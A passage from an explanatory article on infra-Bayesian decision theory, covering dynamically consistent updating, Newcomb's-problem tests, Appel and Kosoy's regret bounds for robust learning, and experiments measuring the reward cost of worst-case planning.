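| Before it knows the weather | Safe | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Before it knows the weather | Risky | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| After sun, with each hypothesis updated by Bayes' rule | Safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After sun, with each hypothesis updated by Bayes' rule | Risky | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The robot plans to take the risky job if the sun shines, but abandons the plan when it does. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by storing each hypothesis as a probability distribution $\mu$ with a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$. Its value for a return function $f$ is

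$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

After sun, hypothesis A has a scale of 0.9, its probability of sun, and an offset of 0.1, which is what rain would have contributed to its expected return. Hypothesis B has a scale of 0.1 and an offset of 0.9. The comparison is then the same as before the robot knew the weather, so the robot keeps to its plan. The final rescaling is the same for both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the ranking. When there is only one hypothesis, which may be an average over many, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

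Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 in the open box and up to 10 in the closed one. The agent chose optimally, taking only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 0.55. But the researchers had given it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its policy, so the test doesn't show that an agent could learn such a dependence from data.

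### Regret bounds for robust learning

Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the model's best worst-case value. Over $T$ rounds, the regret is

$$T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]$$

for the least favourable environment consistent with the model. If this is low for every model in the class, the agent's average reward approaches at least the highest worst-case value among the consistent models. This is a weaker goal than matching the best policy for the actual environment, but that goal can lead to regret that grows exponentially with episode length.

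For a finite class, their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Treat each model as a bettor in a prediction market, and set the odds so that no outcome changes the bettors' expected total wealth.
2. Choose action probabilities that keep regret low under models whose predictions are close to the market's.
3. Act, observe the outcome and settle the bets.

A model consistent with the environment tends to profit when the market's odds fall outside that model's sets. Because no bettor can own more than the total wealth, the market can't keep making large errors relative to such a model. With a million models, the total error in squared Hellinger distance is at most about 19 with 99% confidence, however long the agent runs. An extra, pessimistic bettor keeps the market from persistently predicting too much reward.

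Appel and Kosoy study robust decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, treating the policy for an episode as a single action. They prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, under a condition that roughly limits the total reward per episode to 1. The best earlier bound they cite grows like $T^{2/3}$. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the new bound guarantees an average shortfall of at most 0.1 per episode after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants. The earlier bound, adjusted for its different reward scale, gives the same guarantee at that point and a weaker one after it.

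Their proof uses a kind of model that closely resembles a decision-aware one. At each step and in each state, the model recommends one action and requires only that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r+g(s')\big]\ge c,$$

where $g$ gives each next state a number between 0 and 1 and $c$ is a constant. It allows any outcome for the other actions. Since $g$ acts like a value function, the condition sets a minimum for a single Bellman update. Appel and Kosoy show that every robust decision process in their setting has a simplified version of this kind, which is consistent with the environment whenever the original is. Low regret against the simplified version implies low regret against the original.

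An agent can therefore get the guarantee without predicting next states in detail. Among these results, this is the best support for combining decision-aware models with weaker realizability. But the agent still has to distinguish all $S$ states, and the bound grows with $S$, so the bound would be useless in the world of 100 switches. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient. As of June 2025, Appel and Kosoy considered it an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ in this setting.

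### What caution costs

Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by planning for the worst case. The agent chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the first option also sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent starts with a fixed one. The table gives results for agents that always choose the option with the highest estimated value.

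| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior, but its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's when most worlds were safe. Each choice of the worse option in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing it 99 times.

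In another test, the agent knew only that one option's chance of giving a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and that either chance could change at every step. It always chose the second option, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It would keep doing so even if the first gave more reward every time, because past results don't limit what the chances can be at the next step. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also choose the second option, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, so in this test the agent has an advantage only over Bayesians with worse priors.

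Their implementation handles only single-step choices with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Extending it to large hypothesis classes, continuous states and learned function approximators remains an open problem.
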